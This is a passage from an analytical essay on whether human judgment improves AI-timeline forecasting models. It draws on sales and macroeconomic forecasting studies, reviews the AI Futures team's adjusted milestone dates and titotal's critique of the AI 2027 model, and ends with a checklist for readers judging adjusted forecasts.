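The methods that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 gave SAR dates up to 16 months apart, while the six authors' own medians were at most a year apart. This narrower range is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the median of a mixture of distributions always lies between the earliest and latest of their medians. Authors who weight the same methods differently will therefore have medians no further apart than the methods' medians, regardless of how good their judgment is.

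The change since August is more informative. As of August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for AC alone was January 2030, and SAR is the harder milestone, so their SAR forecasts were more than a year apart. By November, Lifland had moved his forecast at least two years earlier and Kokotajlo at least one. Both were responding mainly to METR's estimate, and Lifland, whose date was later, moved further. In the variance rule, this is a strongly negative covariance, which the December and August adjustments to AC lacked. Some of it may also reflect deference within the group.

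The authors still disagreed on some points, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The odds at those two extremes differ by a factor of about three and a half, and the corresponding medians fall on opposite sides of the start of 2028.

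## Whether judgment added to a model makes the forecast better

An adjustment can widen a disagreement between forecasters and still make each forecast more accurate. Checking whether it improved accuracy requires comparing both the model's original forecast and the adjusted one with the outcome. Nobody can do this yet for AI milestones, but companies and economists have adjusted model forecasts for decades and often learn within months which forecast was closer.

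### Sales forecasts

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In each company, software extrapolated a product's past sales, and staff changed the forecast if they thought it was wrong, for example because a promotion was coming. On average, the changes made forecasts more accurate in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

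An earlier working paper on the same companies, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives figures for the three manufacturers among them. Errors are percentages of actual sales:

| | Downward changes | Upward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 3,392 | 4,013 |
| Average error, software alone | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| Average error after the change | 26.6% | 39.6% |
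| Median error, software alone | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Median error after the change | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 28% | 34% |

Upward changes by staff slightly reduced the median error but increased the average error, because some of them produced very large errors. All the changes together reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculate that banning upward changes would have raised this gain to more than 20 points, but that figure covers only the downward changes. Averaged over every forecast that staff changed, the gain would have been about nine points.

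A change can be imprecise and still improve a forecast, but it must go in the right direction and be less than twice the original error. Suppose the software predicts sales of 600 units and a manager raises this to 650. If the company sells 640, she has gone too far but has still cut the error from 40 units to 10. If it sells 580, she has raised the error from 20 to 70. The manufacturers' staff chose the right direction for 74% of their larger upward changes but only 55% of their smaller ones, which is little better than chance.

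Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because making them takes courage. A manager may have to explain a large change that turns out to be wrong, so she needs good information before making it. Small changes were often hedges or tinkering. They attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism, since these changes often reflected the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

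At the fourth company, a retailer, the staff's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. They seemed to forecast terribly because they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, although they called the result a forecast. An AI forecaster makes the same mistake if she moves her median to a date she considers safe and still calls it her median.

The best recent evidence is less favorable to judgment. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found only weak evidence that staff made good use of knowledge the software lacked, although such knowledge is the usual justification for adjustments. Staff seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues instead.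 Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them, but this requires a record of past errors.

### Economic forecasts and the broken leg

Economists have a better record of adjusting model forecasts. In 1990 McNees, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared four prominent economic modelers' unadjusted forecasts with the adjusted ones they published. Adjustment improved 62% of 841 forecasts for the next quarter, 57% of those for a year ahead and 58% of those for two years ahead.

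The results varied widely by quantity. Adjustment improved 90% of next-quarter forecasts of short-term interest rates but only 36% of those for imports. McNees suggests that adjustment helped with interest rates because the models worked in quarters, while forecasters could look up the latest rates. Reliable import figures arrived late, so forecasters had little to add. Results could also differ by horizon. One modeler's adjustments improved 68% of his next-quarter forecasts but only 33% of his two-year forecasts, although the two-year sample was small.

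AI forecasters often adjust the spread of a distribution as well as its center. In *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021) compared professional forecasters' distributions for British growth and inflation with those of statistical models. Judgment about the center tended to help at short horizons and in uncertain times. Judgment about the spread made forecasts worse at short horizons but could improve forecasts of extreme outcomes further ahead. Judgment about skew, or how lopsided the distribution is, usually made forecasts worse. These results give some support to widening a long-range forecast in both directions, and less to lengthening only its late tail.

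In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument that people should overrule a formula when the case for doing so is very clear, and otherwise very seldom. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is a rare and reliable fact that the formula leaves out, and it nearly settles the question.

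A treaty that shut down the largest data centers would be a "broken leg" for an AI timeline model, meaning a decisive fact that the model leaves out, but a feeling that something will probably go wrong would not. METR's November 2026 estimate of acceleration at Anthropic is harder to classify because it was important and new to the model, as the latest interest rates might be to an economic model, but METR gave it a wide range.

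### What carries over to AI timelines

The twice-the-distance rule is arithmetic, so it applies to dates as well as to sales. The distrust of small changes applies to dates too, because moving a median by a month, as Kokotajlo did in August 2026, makes almost no difference to accuracy, and no later event could show whether the reason for the move was good.

The finding about large changes applies less easily to AI timelines. Sales managers made large changes cautiously because they would know the outcome within weeks. Someone who moves an AI date from 2030 to 2032 faces no such check, so the size of the move is weak evidence of how strong her reasons are.

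Sales staff wanted high sales, but people who forecast AI have varied motives, so the failure of upward adjustments to sales forecasts doesn't show that AI forecasters should prefer later dates. An investor may gain from an early date. A researcher who fears AI may hope for a late date but get more attention by predicting an early one. An adjustment therefore deserves the most suspicion when it moves the forecast toward what the forecaster would like to be true.

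Meehl's advice also depends on the formula having predicted many similar cases well. No AI timeline model has such a record, and modelers guessed many of the parameters in these models. Overruling such a model means replacing one set of judgments with another, which needs less justification than overruling a tested formula. A bad track record would be a reason to adjust a model, but having no track record does not show which way to adjust it.

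### The adjustments so far

The twice-the-distance rule gives a simple way to score a moved median. The adjusted date is closer to the outcome if the milestone arrives on its side of the midpoint between the two dates. The table applies this to five adjustments by the AI Futures team, and the last column assumes that its November 2026 forecasts are about right:

| Adjustment | Model's median | Stated median | Midpoint | Closer on the November 2026 view |
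|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025, SC | December 2028 | 2030 | Autumn 2029 | Model |
| Lifland, December 2025, AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | Autumn 2031 | Model |
| Lifland, January 2026, TED-AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | Autumn 2035 | Stated |
| Halstead, August 2026, AC | About August 2028 | January 2029 | Autumn 2028 | Model |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026, AC | About December 2027 | November 2027 | Late November 2027 | Stated, barely |

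Later forecasts disagree about whether Lifland improved on his model in April 2025 when he moved its date for SC from December 2028 to 2030. In December 2025, when the new model gave later dates, he judged that 2030 had been the better forecast. But by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected SAR, a harder milestone, to arrive in 2027. If SC arrives in mid-2027, the old model's date was a year and a half too late, and Lifland's adjustment doubled the error. Both assessments compare one forecast with another, so a newer forecast could change the conclusion again.

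In the table, every adjustment towards a later date now looks harmful, and every adjustment towards an earlier one looks helpful. These five results are weaker evidence than five separate tests would be, because they all stem from one surprise, the speed of progress in 2026. In a more independent case, Cotra cautiously lowered her estimate of algorithmic progress, which also made her forecast worse.

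The same surprise counts against the August model, which had given the acceleration less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's parameters. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model and thought that, if it was wrong, the acceleration had a 20% chance. Her confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 44%

She was right to discount the model, but a discount that only moved probability towards later dates would have made her forecast less accurate. An allowance for unknown errors should also have made very fast progress more likely, as Kokotajlo's did in December 2025. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion, so the team does not yet know which of its assumptions to change.

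All of this depends on the acceleration being real and mostly due to AI, which Tadepalli disputes. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this answer implies that AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. If he is right, the August model was much less wrong than the team believes.

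Part of the difference may come from the comparison with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Researchers would presumably give up more to avoid working without any AI. But people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked about trade-offs than when asked about multiples, and trade-off questions are close to the definition of an Automated Coder. If a company asked its managers the question in that definition every quarter, the milestone would be much easier to date.

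No arrival date can be scored yet. The team's November update still places SAR and TED-AI in the future, and the earliest stated median for AC in the table is November 2027. Even when a milestone arrives, it will provide only one result. Halstead lowered his probability of AC by January 2030 from the model's figure of about 70% to 60%. The model's figure will score better if AC arrives by then and Halstead's will if it doesn't, but either result is quite likely under both figures. Separating a true rate of 60% from one of 70% by two standard errors would take about 90 independent forecasts of this kind.

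Forecasters can test their adjustments sooner by predicting near-term quantities, such as next quarter's revenue or coding uplift, and publishing both the model's number and their own. The August model's forecast could be found wrong in November only because the model also simulated the pace of progress before any milestone.

### titotal and the April 2025 model

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. He argued that the model had very little empirical support and that its authors had used their own judgment where readers would expect data.

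His main target was the superexponential curve for time horizons. In that version of the model, the time horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even if AI does not speed up research. The shape of the curve also makes other disagreements matter less. Lifland thought SC would need a time horizon of ten working years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Getting from the shorter horizon to the longer one, an 80-fold increase, takes 28 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

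Lifland argued on conceptual grounds that growth must become faster than exponential at some point, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length effectively has an infinite time horizon. This argument reasonably supports the curve's general shape, but not any particular date. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the 11 available data points, and their forecasts for superhuman coding ranged from within a year to never.

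His clearest example of judgment replacing data concerned RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. In the model's documentation, a curve fitted to past scores gave an estimate, with 80% confidence, that AI would match the best human on the test between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges that the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Readers would have taken these adjusted ranges for results of the fitted curve.

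Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland agreed that the documentation should have disclosed these changes, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding several mistakes. But he strongly defended using intuition to adjust parameters that come from data. When titotal fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores without setting a maximum, the curve leveled off almost immediately, at about half the score of the reference solutions. Those solutions showed that much higher scores were possible, so Lifland thought the fit deserved no weight. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case, because a reliable fact from outside the data rules out the formula's answer.

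Lifland also thought that nobody could test every part of a model that included all the important factors. He called his the "least bad" model available and said that publishing it let people like titotal criticize it. He has a point about including the factors, because leaving one out means assuming that it has no effect, which is also a judgment. But this argument justifies a rough estimate only if readers can see that it is rough, and the RE-Bench documentation hid that. Lifland at first doubted that the critique would move his median much, then added that it might.

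Fast progress in 2026 does not settle the argument in the model's favor, because the April 2025 model exaggerated AI's effect on research. If a superhuman coder (SC) arrived early, the model's forecast would be nearly right, but partly for the wrong reasons.

### What a model adds to beliefs formed without it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the argument about curves missed how the scenario came about. In his view, hardly anyone involved expected fast AI progress because of the curve fitting. They had broader reasons, wrote a scenario based on them, and used the curves to check that it did not contradict known trends.

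After discussing the history with Lifland, Kokotajlo answered that Habryka's account was partly right but understated the models' role. The scenario's date came from Kokotajlo's own median, which rested on arguments about training AI for long tasks and on a crude early version of the model. The finished version was mostly a check, but he said they would have rewritten the scenario if it had led them to think 2027 was implausible. Lifland likewise told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

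If Habryka is even partly right, the model's date is not independent support for its authors' beliefs. Suppose a modeler already expects AI in 2028, chooses parameters that seem reasonable to her, and gets 2028. She has learned that her beliefs are consistent with one another. A reader who counts her intuition and her model as two sources will be too confident. A small adjustment to the model's date isn't reassuring either, because she may have already put her opinion into the parameters.

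A model is still a useful check on judgment if it can show that a forecast is wrong. Modeling led both Kokotajlo and Lifland to change their medians, and the published code let titotal find the assumptions that mattered most. The August 2026 model gave a probability for the pace of progress in November, so the team could tell within three months that something was wrong with it, whereas someone who had predicted only "2029" could have explained the same news away.

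### Caution, seeing the answer first and lopsided updates

Some forecasters, including Karnofsky and Kokotajlo, have treated caution as a reason for later dates. But whether a later date is cautious depends on which mistake would be worse. A late date protects a forecaster from ridicule if nothing happens, but it can leave a government unprepared if AI arrives sooner. Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to forecast the most likely demand first and only then allow for the costs of ordering too much or too little. Similarly, an AI forecaster can state her honest median and then recommend preparing for her 10th percentile. If she builds caution into the median, people who are more worried about a different mistake cannot remove it.

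Seeing the result before choosing the parameters causes a subtler bias. In reply to critics of the April 2025 model, Lifland said he had tried not to tune it to his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He told AXRP that for the newer model, he first estimated how hard it would be for AI to get from one time horizon to another, without seeing what this implied for the curve. He then chose the parameter that best fit those estimates. The estimates were still intuitions, but he could not have picked them to get a particular date. He thinks forecasts will depend on such intuitions until people agree on a trend to extrapolate.

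Tadepalli thinks that people reacted too quickly to METR's report and that their updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". There is a simple test for this. Before a report comes out, a forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose she gives SAR by the end of 2027 a 40% chance. She thinks there is a 30% chance that METR will find a large acceleration, which would raise her to 65%. If METR finds none, she has to fall to 29%, because

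0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 29% ≈ 40%

If the forecaster would have stayed at 40% after a dull report, her expected probability was already 47.5% before she read the report. Either she should have started higher or she should adjust less in response to the report.

The test also applies to news that suggests a later date. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's latest models caught up on public benchmarks, although its reported progress in automating research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. He takes this as evidence that AI help with research does not yet determine which lab leads. He admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which makes the evidence modest. But someone who moved her date much earlier because of METR should be able to say whether DeepMind's catching up moved it later, and by how much.

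Moving in the same direction repeatedly does not prove bias, since several surprises in a row can point the same way. The AI Futures team has also moved its forecast later, in 2025, when it found errors in its model. Lifland's longer record suggests that he reacted too slowly to evidence, which is the opposite of Tadepalli's complaint. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If a forecaster can guess the direction of her next update, she has not fully used the evidence she already has.

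### A test for readers

The evidence from other fields and the record so far suggest four questions to ask about an adjusted forecast:

1. Did the forecaster publish both the raw output and the stated forecast, for the same milestone and at several points of the distribution?
2. Does each change have its own direction and size?
3. Did she write down her reasons, and the size of any general discount, before she saw the result?
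4. Has she gone back to compare both numbers with what happened?

If only the stated forecast is public, readers should treat it as one person's opinion and give it no extra weight for the model behind it. This would have applied to the RE-Bench ranges until titotal read the code.

Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC passes on the first question but only partly on the second, because a reader who rejects his worry about training data can't tell how much of the year-and-a-half adjustment to remove. Halstead's takeoff rules do better on the second question because each has its own numbers.

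Forecasters can easily meet the third condition by writing down their prior and the weight they will give the model before they run it, or a rule such as "add six months if the model has no term for retraining". If they choose the adjustment after seeing the model's date, readers have reason to suspect that they chose it to reach a date they already believed.

Forecasters most easily neglect the last question. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Keeping a record may not be enough. Fildes and colleagues report in their working paper that, among the three manufacturers, 43% of the upward changes that followed a change in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction. An AI forecaster has far fewer chances to learn from her mistakes,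 so she should score her adjustments on every quarterly quantity she can and cut back on the kinds that keep making her forecasts worse.
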